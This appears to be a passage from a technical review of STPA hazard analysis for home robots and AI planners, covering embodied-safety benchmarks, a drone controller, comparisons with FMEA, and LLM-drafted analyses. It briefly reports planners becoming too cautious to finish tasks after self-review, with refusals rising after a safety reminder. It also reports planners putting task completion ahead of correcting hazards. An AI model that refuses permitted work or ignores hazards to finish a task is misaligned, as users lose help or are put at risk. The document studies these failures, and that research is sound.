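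Models had more trouble when the safe plan needed extra steps. In one task, a kitchen robot added salt without first checking how salty the dish was. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the share done safely also fell, by 19 points on average. GPT-5-mini still produced workable plans almost every time, but its safety score fell by 23 points. A home robot will usually have dozens of skills unrelated to the current request, so tests that list only relevant actions probably overstate how safely it would plan.

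### Noticing a hazard and correcting it

A robot may also find a hazard that it did not create. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) put six such hazards into simulated kitchens, including a lit burner, an open fridge, a phone in the sink and metal in the microwave. The study tested eleven models from the Qwen 2.5 VL, Qwen 3 VL, Gemma 3 and Gemini families. One copy of each model acted as a judge and reported any hazard. Another acted as the planner and had to correct the hazard before continuing its task.

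Given a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 92.5% of the hazards as judge and corrected 60.1% as planner. The researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost. Qwen 3 VL 32B, the open model that corrected the most hazards, noticed 57% and corrected 20%. When nothing was wrong, it chose the expected handling step 81% of the time, so it could plan well enough otherwise. Most of the wrong choices were steps towards the original goal, so Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize finishing the task over correcting the hazard.

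The scoring probably makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A planner had to name the one listed correction and label its purpose "Remove Hazard", so closing the fridge for another stated reason counted as a failure. But the test was lenient in that the researchers supplied the correct history of actions at every step, so a planner's earlier mistakes did not carry over into later steps. Some planners still lost track of the task. After cooling a potato and taking it out of the fridge, one model tried to put it back in instead of closing the door.

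Passing the judge's warning to the planner raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's average success rate from 20% to 33%. Its success rate rose from under 1% to 71% for metal and flammable objects in the microwave, but fell from 71% to 44% for lit burners. The judges also raised many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard at 87% of the steps where the researchers had not put one, and a robot that stopped for each of those warnings would stop too often to be useful in a kitchen.

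### Single actions and whole plans

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Toshiba's Cambridge laboratory, asked nine models to judge 1,000 single actions and then to write complete plans for 243 household tasks. It included as many safe actions as unsafe ones, so that a model could not score well by calling everything unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99% of the unsafe actions and accepted 77% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B caught 92% and accepted 93%. Both models can therefore tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

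The plans run in a text-only simulator, where an average scene has 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A robot that has to microwave a slice of potato may find a metal spoon in the microwave, a dirty plate and a second potato past its date. It must also not leave the burner on or the fridge open when it finishes. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of the tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%. Qwen3-32B, which judged single actions most accurately, completed 31% safely.

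Much of this drop comes from the number of hazards in each plan. A single missed hazard makes the whole plan unsafe, so a planner that handles each of 12 hazards correctly 98% of the time will produce hazard-free plans about 78% of the time (0.98^12). At 92% per hazard, the figure is 37%. Qwen3-32B's best result was about 51% of plans without a hazard, which is better than this rough calculation predicts from its single-action score, though it failed further tasks by not finishing them. The calculation assumes that hazards are independent and that every plan meets all of them, which is not quite true. Even so, a model can do badly on long tasks without getting worse at handling individual hazards, because small error rates add up.

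The instructions also mattered a great deal. The single-action test included a safety reminder, but the most basic version of the planning test did not, and Gemini 3 Pro completed only 36% of tasks safely in that version. Adding general safety guidelines and two examples of careful plans raised this to 76%, and having the model review its plan added another two points. But review can also make a planner too cautious or confused to finish. GPT-5-mini completed 80% of tasks without review and 61% with it.

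Farag and colleagues also recorded when the hazards occurred. For most models, they arose while the plan was running, but in 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, the hazard was one that remained after the plan ended, such as an appliance left on.

### The failures sorted as unsafe control actions

None of these studies uses STPA, but most of the failures they report are easy to restate as UCAs. The examples below come from these studies.

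| UCA type | Failure, worded as a UCA | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The planner closes the microwave while a cat is in the door's path | Right belief, wrong command |
| Given | The planner pours from both containers when their labels read ammonia and bleach | Right belief, wrong command |
| Not given | The planner does not check how salty the dish is before adding salt | Missing feedback, which the planner could have requested |
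| Not given | The planner does not close the fridge after taking out the cooled potato | Wrong process model: it acts as if the potato still needs cooling |
| Not given | The planner does not switch off the burner at the end of the task | Right information, wrong command |
| Out of order | The planner starts the microwave before removing a metal spoon | Missing feedback if it has only an image; otherwise right belief, wrong command |

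SafetyALFRED gives the best estimate of how much missing feedback contributes to failures, because it tested every model with and without the written description. From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 53% of the hazards and corrected 33%. The description raised these figures to 92.5% and 60%. Better sensing would therefore help considerably but still leave two in five hazards uncorrected. Zhang et al. and Farag et al. gave their models complete descriptions, so poor sensors cannot explain the failures in those studies.

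The largest group in *Look Before You Jump In*, in which the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard, is harder to classify. The cat was in the image, so if the analyst counts every image the planner receives as part of its process model, as in the tea analysis, the planner had the information and failed to use it. This affects the choice of repair, since a sharper camera would do little but added text might help. When the researchers added a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37% to 30% of episodes and refusals rose from 27% to 37%.

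Badly executed commands, the remaining cause, hardly appear in the results. Only the CISPA researchers and Sun and colleagues had the models move an arm. The CISPA simulator checks each scene for one particular harm, so if the robot drops a knife somewhere unexpected, the episode counts as a failed task without harm, even though an analyst would want to know where the knife landed.

### Timing, duration and the user's own commands

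The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about commands that come too late, because in all five the scene changes only when the robot acts. A cat cannot jump onto the side table while the planner is running, as it does in the tea example. Some indirect evidence suggests that planners would handle such cases badly, since the models seem to check for danger at the start of a task and seldom again. In the CISPA tests, 88% of the refusals came before the arm had moved. Sun and colleagues counted 214 refusals on the physical robot, of which only 12 came partway through a task. In 11 of those 12, the clue had already been legible in the first image.

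Duration gets just as little coverage, because most of the benchmarks' commands are single steps that either happen or do not. Where the robot has separate commands for "on" and "off", the UCA behind a burner left on is a missing "off" rather than a command that lasts too long. Testing duration properly would require commands that become dangerous if they continue too long, such as a grip that holds on after the user has started to pull, or a speed limit that stays in force after the load has changed.

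The user in these benchmarks only gives the opening instruction and never approves a plan, cancels one or presses stop. "Close the microwave", said while a cat is in the way, is itself a UCA by the user. The CISPA tests measure whether the planner stops it, but not how a user comes to give such an instruction. The planner can act, report that it has finished or refuse, but it cannot ask a question. A robot in a home could say that the cat is in the way and wait for it to move. Letting the planner ask questions might well reduce the harm, and would show whether it asks them sensibly or too often.

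### RL-STPA and a drone in the wind

All the planners above issue commands that a person can read. For a controller that turns sensor readings directly into motion, an analyst can use RL-STPA, the phase-by-phase testing that Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed in April 2026. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. Their case study shows the procedure's results and how easily an analyst can substitute a test result for the hazard it was meant to measure.

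They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps and then examined how it flew around trees. For this phase they wrote four UCAs, one for each type:

- the controller does not avoid an obstacle on a critical approach
- it swerves when there is no obstacle
- it starts to avoid the obstacle too late
- it does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough

They then flew the drone past a single tree in increasing wind:

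| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The researchers used the recorded paths to attribute most of the failures to the last UCA on their list, although in the wind the drone both overreacted and underreacted. They placed this UCA under "stopped too soon, applied too long". Leveson and Thomas put a command of the wrong strength under "given". If this UCA is moved there, the drone analysis also has no UCA about duration.

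An engineer can see from the paths when the drone fails, but not why the network made it turn by that amount. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore proposed either limiting the drone to winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles like those in training, or training it further in stronger wind, with a penalty for flying too close. They have not yet reported whether the extra training worked.

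The proposed limit does not fit their own hazard analysis, which lists coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle as a hazard. The drone came that close even in still air, but those flights counted as successes because it did not crash. Under STPA, the controller had already reached a hazard in the conditions it was trained for. Anyone who applies STPA to a home robot should record the hazard itself. For the tea robot, that means counting each time a mug of scalding tea passes over the user's lap, whether or not any spills.

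### Using test results in an STPA

Test results are most useful for deciding which UCAs to analyze first, because intuition about which ones a planner is likely to issue can be wrong. The models in *Look Before You Jump In* put medicine or cleaning products in the wrong place in 61% of the poisoning episodes and caused harm in only 9% of the electrical ones, although many analysts would worry about an electric shock before a closed medicine bottle. The electrical figure is low partly because the arm rarely got the tip of a tool into a socket. A more dexterous robot would raise that figure with no change in the planner, so an analyst should consider how often the model attempted the act as well as how often harm resulted.

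Tests can also suggest contexts that nobody had listed. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 steered clear of a baby but left medicine beside the child, a hazard that a list dealing only with collisions would not include. When GPT-6 Astra directly controlled the joints of Sun and colleagues' physical robot, it refused half the requests to put a screwdriver into a toaster, on the grounds that it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". An analyst could take this as a sign that the control structure lacks feedback about the toaster's state.

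A UCA stays on the list even when a planner passes the test, because the *STPA Handbook* defines a UCA by whether the command would lead to a hazard in the worst case, not by how often the controller gives it. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in the 48 episodes that put a person or animal at risk of a burn or scald, but handing over scalding tea remains unsafe whichever model does the planning. The 48 episodes are also not strong evidence of how rarely the model causes such harm. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, and they were not independent, since they consisted of 16 scenes in three wordings each.

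A good test result can justify working on another unsafe control action (UCA) first, but not leaving out a safeguard against serious injury. This is because the result applies only to the model and prompt tested, and adding one reminder changed the average harm rate by seven percentage points. A manufacturer that replaces the planner or edits its instructions has to run the tests again, but the UCA and the constraint against it stay the same.

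## STPA compared with FMEA and fault trees, and the hours it takes

A manufacturer that already runs an FMEA on its robots should add STPA only if it finds enough hazards that the FMEA misses to justify the engineers' time. Researchers have rarely measured both the hazards found and the time spent. The best evidence is one experiment with students, and much of the rest comes from people who teach or promote STPA.

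### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis at the University of Stuttgart. The participants were 21 students, 16 of them on a master's programme, who knew something about embedded software but little about safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly split the students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems, using a different method for each: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The pairing of method and system differed between groups, so each system was analysed with all three methods.

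Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to analyse the system on paper. The seven students then merged their findings into one list of software safety requirements, which are much like the safety constraints in STPA. One might be that the controller must not close a door on a passenger.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by recall and coverage. Recall is the number of requirements a group found with one method, divided by the total found with all three. Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those that deal with missing input, wrong output or missing feedback. The students recorded their own working times.

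| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups were more effective than the FMEA groups (p = 0.021) and the fault tree groups (p = 0.001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. FMEA was also more effective than fault trees (p = 0.044). STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA (p = 0.006) and 28 minutes longer than fault trees (p = 0.002). The six-minute difference between FMEA and fault trees could easily be chance. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. But when asked whether each method's notation was easy to draw, their most common answer was "strongly agree" for FMEA and fault trees and "neutral" for STPA.

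The STPA groups found 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time, or about 10% more per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the quicker methods more efficient, but they ignore how much each method produced. For a group of seven, STPA's extra 22 minutes add up to about two and a half person-hours.

The true gap in time is probably larger. The published mean, median and spread fit STPA times of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group seems to have used its full two hours and might have continued with more time.

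### What the experiment counted

The comparison involved 21 students but produced only nine lists, three for each method, because each group handed in one joint list per task. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals, and they planned a further study with industrial experts. Two hours of training also favors whichever method is quickest to learn, which is unlikely to be STPA.

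"Recall" normally means the share of the real cases that a test catches. Here there was no independent list of the requirements each system needed, so the total was the requirements the groups wrote down. The three average shares add up to exactly 100%. That could happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, but this is unlikely for a train door. More likely, a requirement that appeared on two lists counted twice in the total. If so, the figures show that the STPA groups wrote longer lists, but not how much of each list the other groups also found.

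The count also gives every requirement the same weight, so three minor requirements about a door sensor outweigh the one that stops the door from crushing somebody. The scheme for sorting requirements into types came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also have a stake in the method because they develop software for it, described in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016). However, the students did not know the hypotheses, and the groups worked in separate rooms.

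Taken at face value, 44% against 33% is a useful advantage for STPA, but the gap is much smaller than one would expect if FMEA could not detect most software problems.

### Does STPA find everything the older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim in their handbook that STPA finds everything the traditional methods find, and more. Slides from an October 2025 engineering conference, published by USENIX (2025), describe STPA's output as a "Comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

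The theory behind the claim is reasonable. STPA's last step includes component failures, so any failure in an FMEA that can lead to a listed hazard also belongs in an STPA.

STPA has no equivalent of FMEA's parts list, so an analyst may not think of a fault like the bad contact in the tea robot's stop button. A team that spends all its time on unsafe control actions (UCAs) and never reaches STPA's last step will list almost no hardware faults.

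The coverage figures from Stuttgart are the closest thing to a test of the claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define the total as the number of requirement types that the three methods found between them, and the STPA groups found 70% of it on average. The other 30% would then have come only from an FMEA or a fault tree. This counts less against the claim if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used one set of types for all three systems, as the round percentages suggest, because some types may not have come up at all for a given system. Their paper gives no examples of requirements that only an older method produced.

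Evidence for the claim comes mainly from Leveson and her collaborators. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise a 2014 study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the recommended safety process for civil aircraft, which combines several methods including FMEA and fault trees. Leveson's team used an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example and reported that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson designed STPA for those areas, and the study also compared how the methods treat people and software. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also published *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), but Thomas co-developed the method. A fairer test would have separate teams analyse the same design and an outsider merge their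 lists and mark the overlaps.

Even a complete list of causes from STPA would not fully replace an FMEA, because FMEA scores usually include likelihood, which STPA leaves out. A manufacturer that can afford either a better gripper motor or a better wrist sensor needs to know which one fails more often, and STPA does not estimate that. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) call the two methods complementary in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. They also interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry. The interviewees thought both methods could bring useful structure to their work but would be hard to fit into fast-moving companies. These were first reactions to a description of the methods, since nobody in the study carried out either analysis.

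### A missing message at Google

A case from Google shows the sort of problem STPA is good at exposing. In a December 2024 USENIX article, Google engineers describe software that adjusts how much computing capacity each internal service may use. If a service regularly uses less than its quota, the software reduces the quota. The obvious UCA is reducing a quota below what the service needs.

Google's engineers took great care over how their software calculated new quotas, but much less over the usage figures it used. In 2021 the software received a figure for an important service that was far too low. The calculation worked as designed, and the software scheduled a cut to that service's quota. It held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody had arranged for it to notify anyone, so the cut went ahead and caused a major outage.

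The tea robot has the same gap when its planner sends it out of the kitchen without having received a signal that the kettle is off. An FMEA team might still have noticed the missing message at Google, because to score how easily a failure would be detected, the team has to ask who would be told about it. The article compares STPA with Google's earlier practice of studying data-flow diagrams and learning from past outages, not with FMEA. It is therefore good evidence that STPA is better than no formal hazard analysis, but weaker evidence that it is better than a careful FMEA.

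### Reported effort, from 50 hours to several years

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months on Google's first pilot. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. "Part-time" could mean one day a week or four, so the total is between two and eight months of one engineer's time. The later USENIX article reports that an analysis usually takes "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way.

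Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, describe a much smaller analysis, of a Google programme that selects training material on generative AI for the company's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. They found that the divisions' representatives had too little support and that the programme's leaders needed better status reports. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "Not exhaustive", a more modest claim than the one in the conference slides. A home robot can scald someone and has many more physical states to consider than a training programme, so 50 hours is probably near the minimum for a useful analysis of one.

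These figures exclude the time it takes to learn STPA. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that people in a two-day workshop struggled to choose a level of detail that kept the control structure diagram manageable without hiding the commands that matter. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, though one team noticed missing feedback as soon as it had drawn a diagram with only four. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most attendees never analysed their own system afterwards.

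Inexperience can also ruin a large project. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. They scored it against SAE J3307, the industry standard for the method. Of 70 items, the project had fully addressed none, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57. The other two did not apply. The engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. They had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its steps. Thomas and Young point out that the standard appeared only in March 2025, so the team may not have had it for most of the project.

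Thomas and Young contrast this with the US Air Force, which trained a team and completed a facilitated analysis in about one to two weeks before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. They conclude that teams need training and a facilitator. Both earn part of their income from such services, and their reasoning makes the method hard to fault, because any bad result can be blamed on bad execution. Their conclusion is still plausible, since Google had difficulty teaching STPA. But for a robot manufacturer with no STPA specialist, the method's drawbacks include the risk of doing it badly.

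### A factory robot reduced to one controller

Published robot analyses seldom report the hours they took, and the dressing and mammography studies don't either. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) at least shows how much was left out.

Their robot is a heavy-duty arm on a driverless platform, and it works beside people in a factory with no fence between them. In its three modes, the platform drives itself between tasks, stands still while an operator guides the arm by hand to pick something up, and moves sideways with the operator during drilling. To keep the analysis manageable, Adriaensen and colleagues covered only the controller that issues the platform's drive and steering commands.

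The controller's process model has six variables. Five are yes-or-no: whether the operator is close, whether the operator is moving, whether the safety stop is active, whether the platform is in the expected mode and whether its position signal is correct. The sixth, the platform's motion, has three values. Together they allow 96 contexts (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3). The analysis covers four commands, each of which the controller may give or not give, so a full table would have 768 rows. Adriaensen and colleagues printed 33, and many of those combine several contexts.

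The short table still led to useful findings. While drilling, the operator stands with their back to the platform, which should move only sideways. If the controller wrongly allowed it to steer in any direction, it could approach the operator unnoticed. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore want every mode change to be apparent at the handles the operator is holding.

They also found that a safety stop can conceal other faults. Suppose the platform has stopped because someone is too close, but its position signal is also wrong and it is in the wrong mode. The platform is correctly standing still, so the operator sees no sign of either fault until the stop is released and it drives off. They noticed this because they had added a row in which several things were wrong at once. The tea robot could have a similar problem if the user releases the stop button and the planner resumes with an image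 from several minutes earlier.

Adriaensen and colleagues write that a full STPA needs "substantial time and personnel resources", as they think any comprehensive analysis does. They say that checking every context for every controller would require software that verifies a formal model of the system.

### Opening up the trained model

Most analysts treat a machine-learning model as a single box in the control structure. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with such models, including several on mobile and collaborative robots. They compared the papers on five points, which did not include effort. They also proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds the people who prepare the data and train and test the model, and divides the model into its internal layers.

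DeepSTPA was tried on an automatic emergency brake for cars, in which a neural network learns by trial and error when to brake. DeepSTPA identified unsafe control actions that an analysis of the finished brake would not include. In one, a developer writes an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the network's behaviour during training. In another, a layer of the network has settings too coarse to extract enough information from its input.

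Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of ordinary STPA as "Low" and those of DeepSTPA, their extension of it, as "High". They give no hours, so the ratings show only that DeepSTPA takes longer. In the same table, they rate ordinary STPA as finding hazards "Partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "Comprehensively".

For a home robot, including the developers in the analysis is more useful than dividing the network into layers. A manufacturer that rents its planner from an AI company cannot inspect the layers, and a badly chosen layer setting is a cause of unsafe commands, not a command itself. A developer's decisions do count as commands, and standard STPA already allows them in the UCA table. One UCA for the tea robot would be "The engineer releases the 'hand over' skill after training it only with empty mugs." Writing that row takes a few minutes.

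### From 40 entries to 11,808

The size of the table depends on how finely the analyst divides the commands and the contexts. The tea robot's table has 40 entries for ten control actions. One of those actions is "call a skill", which covers everything from filling the kettle to handing over a mug. If the robot has 12 skills and the analyst lists each one separately, there are 21 control actions and 84 entries.

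Context multiplies the number of rows further. If the analyst considers whether someone is within the arm's reach, whether the user has pressed stop, and whether the robot is holding something at a tilt, these three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and the table grows to 672 rows. If the robot can also use each skill on 30 kinds of object, there are 360 combinations of skill and object plus the nine other control actions, and the table grows to 11,808 rows.

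| How the analyst divides the work | Control actions | Contexts for each | Rows (with four UCA types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call a skill" as one action | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Each of 12 skills listed | 21 | 1 | 84 |
| Three yes-or-no conditions added | 21 | 8 | 672 |
| 30 kinds of object for each skill | 369 | 8 | 11,808 |
| Objects sorted into four groups | 57 | 8 | 1,824 |
| Four groups, and all contexts after "stop" merged | 57 | 5 | 1,140 |

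At one minute per row, 672 rows take about 11 hours and 11,808 rows take nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Rows that need discussion would probably take longer. This estimate covers only the search for UCAs, and the analyst would still have to explain why each one might occur.

The analyst doesn't have to write out every row. The 15 UCAs for the tea robot came from asking, for each of the 40 entries, when the command would be unsafe. The long table helps the analyst find cases they missed. In a 2016 paper, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner build such tables with software. Their train-door controller has four variables: the state of the door, whether someone is in the doorway, whether the train is moving and whether it is at the platform. The software generates the combinations, and the analyst judges for each one whether closing the door, or failing to close it, would be hazardous. Generating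 rows takes little work, and software might also help to judge them, but a person has to be responsible for the judgements.

Teaching the robot to water the plants adds no new part, so the eight rows in the earlier FMEA would stay as they are. FMEA therefore takes little work to maintain, but for the same reason the table would never show that the robot might water a plant next to a power strip.

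### What grouping saves and what it hides

The most effective way to shorten the table is to sort objects by what makes them dangerous. Using four groups (hot, sharp, fragile and none of these) cuts it from 11,808 rows to 1,824. One constraint on handing over hot objects then covers tea, soup and a pan.

Contexts can be merged too. Once the user has pressed stop, the robot should not move, regardless of who is nearby or what it is holding. The four contexts in which stop has been pressed therefore become one, leaving five contexts and 1,140 rows. At a minute each, those rows would take 19 hours.

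But that rule has an exception, because the robot still has to bring a tilted kettle upright. An analyst who merged the rows before examining them would miss this context, the only one in which the correct response is different. It would be safer to judge a sample of the separate rows first and merge only those with the same answer and the same reason for it.

Sorting objects into groups has similar risks. A closed medicine bottle is not hot, sharp or fragile, so it would go into the harmless group. Yet in the CISPA tests, planners caused harm most often in the poisoning category. Adding a "poisonous" group fixes that mistake, but a button battery that a toddler could swallow might still count as harmless.

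Some objects belong in two groups, and some change groups. A china mug of hot tea is both hot and fragile, but half an hour later it is only fragile. If "hot" is a permanent label in the robot's software, the robot will either refuse to hand over cold tea or treat a recently emptied kettle as safe. The analyst has to define "hot" as a current state and then identify what feedback would let the robot detect it.

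Other dangers involve two objects. A metal spoon can start a fire if the robot leaves it in a microwave, and two cleaning products that are safe in separate cupboards may be dangerous in the same bucket. Thirty kinds of object make 435 pairs, so listing every pair for each skill would be impractical. An analyst can instead start from the hazard and ask which pairs could produce a fire or a toxic gas. This requires some knowledge of chemistry and household appliances, which the table does not contain.

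### Is a general-purpose robot too broad to analyse?

Doshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about this breadth. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements, and they recommend building each agent for a single task.

Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. They start by requiring that emails about a changed meeting not reveal private information. A program cannot check this because "private" is undefined. They therefore define an event's details as private from anyone not attending it, and forbid emails that would reveal those details to such a person. This rule is precise enough to enforce, but only because the agent's scope is so narrow that they know every tool it has and every kind of data it handles.

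A home robot has no such limits. Its owner may want tea today and help with a blown fuse tomorrow. The rule "Do not injure anyone" applies to both requests but gives a program nothing to check. A program can easily check "Do not hand over tea above 60 °C", but that rule does not cover the fuse.

One reply is that the analysis can start from skills and hazards instead of requests. People can ask for anything, but the robot can respond only through its skills, and the list of hazards is short. A constraint can connect a skill to a hazard, such as a rule that the robot must not hand over anything hot enough to scald. That rule covers soup, a hot-water bottle and things nobody thought of when designing the robot. The rules that Doshi and colleagues wrote take the same form, since they govern every use of "send email" rather than the rescheduling of one particular meeting. This approach requires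 the robot to have named skills, so it does not help with a vision-language-action model used alone.

It also depends on the robot being able to check the condition. A sensor can detect that a mug is too hot, but no sensor can determine whether a tablet is the right one for this person this morning.

Dangers that lie in no single skill are harder to handle. Suppose a user with poor balance asks the robot to put a step stool in front of a high cupboard. The robot carries the stool without hitting anything and sets it down on a level floor, so every skill meets its constraint. The user then climbs up and falls. An analyst can add a rule about step stools, but only after someone thinks of it, and similar cases will keep turning up. The objection from Doshi and colleagues therefore still partly holds. Working with skills and hazards makes the problem smaller, but analysts must still imagine what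 people will do with the robot's help.

A manufacturer could limit the robot to groups of objects that its analysts have examined, without restricting what people may say to it. The robot would ask or decline when it met anything else. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in exchange for guarantees, and they suggest that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for agents. But for someone who lives alone and relies on the robot, frequent refusals are a loss, and the tea analysis lists them as one. The manufacturer could start with a few groups and add others as analysts examine them. Each new group adds 240 rows to the shortest version of the table with named skills and objects. At a minute a row, that takes about four hours, not including testing the robot with the new objects.

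## Language models as analysts of robot hazards

Much of the work in an STPA is filling tables with text, which a language model can do in minutes. Engineers can have a model draft the STPA while they design the robot, or have it examine each of the user's commands just before the robot acts. Researchers have tried both, mostly with older, less capable models, so current models may well do better.

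### Unsafe control actions drafted from a diagram

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes free software from a University of Toronto group that splits the four steps of STPA between people and a model. Engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o then receives these lists, an image of the diagram and some example UCAs, and writes as many new UCAs as the engineers request. An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds others, and the model drafts loss scenarios from the result. The model can also suggest which hazards lead to which losses.

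The group tried this on the aircraft brake example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs (78%) correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful. In an earlier study, which gave ChatGPT one control action at a time and no diagram, only about half of the UCAs were correct.

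The 98% for scenarios is less impressive than it looks because the group's list of hazards included some that the handbook takes from other systems. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned those hazards, and the raters accepted all 22. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Another gives the structural failure of a wing as the cause, the kind of broken part that an FMEA would list. Neither explains why a controller would give an unsafe command.

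The ratings also don't measure omissions, because nobody counted how many of the handbook's UCAs the model missed. The group compared the model's output with a human-made analysis only for the links between hazards and losses. Across 75 pairs from five handbook examples, GPT-4o agreed with the handbook on 66 (88%). It found every link in the handbook's analyses and added nine others. In the military aviation example, the figures imply that it linked all 21 pairs. Some of the extra links were reasonable, such as one between a bystander's exposure to radiation and physical injury. But the handbook is public, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen these examples in training.

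### Chatbots without an analyst

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini do the whole analysis in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, a University of York study published in *Safety Science*. The chatbots applied STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find ways that ordinary variation in a system's activities could combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format. Both chatbots failed to reason about the system as a whole, and neither followed up on its own earlier outputs. The second fault is particularly damaging in STPA because each step builds on the one before.

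In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation hosted by MIT, ChatGPT similarly left out the handbook's criteria until the user asked for them, then left them out again. Language models have also performed poorly with other methods. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models produced were valid. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton were more hopeful in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, after exploratory trials in which an analyst questioned the chatbot interactively.

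### A tool that runs STPA on itself

The July 2026 tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* relies less on the model's memory. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. It must then fill each slot the software creates or explain why the slot does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague constraints ("adequate", "timely") and standards missing from a reference list. The tool blocks the PDF and email versions until the analysis passes or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

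The slots cover only the control actions that the model has put in the control structure. If it overlooked the tea robot's stop button, there would be no slot for when pressing the button is dangerous. Repeating the request helps only to a limited extent. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) used STPA to test how thoroughly models read. Several models found more of the expected items when prompted up to four times, but all levelled off at about 92%.

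Tetteh, Shrestha, Waite and Fleming, who built the self-analysing tool, treated the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers and applied the four UCA types to them. The hazards they found include these:

- The tool does not log a call to the model, so nobody can trace where an item came from.
- The tool's standing instructions change between runs, or two parts of an analysis come from different model versions.
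- The tool reports that two models disagree completely when they have only used different names for the same controller.
- Someone emails a report that still contains known errors.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system to steer the analysis.

They turned these into eight rules for running the tool, alongside 21 for writing the analysis. The hazards don't include an obvious one, that the engineer approves a fluent draft without checking for what is missing. However, several of the 21 rules make the tool prompt for gaps.

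The group tested the 21 rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or skipping a UCA type. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the share of requests handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The score measures only how the tool behaves in a single reply, so it doesn't show whether the tool finds the important hazards.

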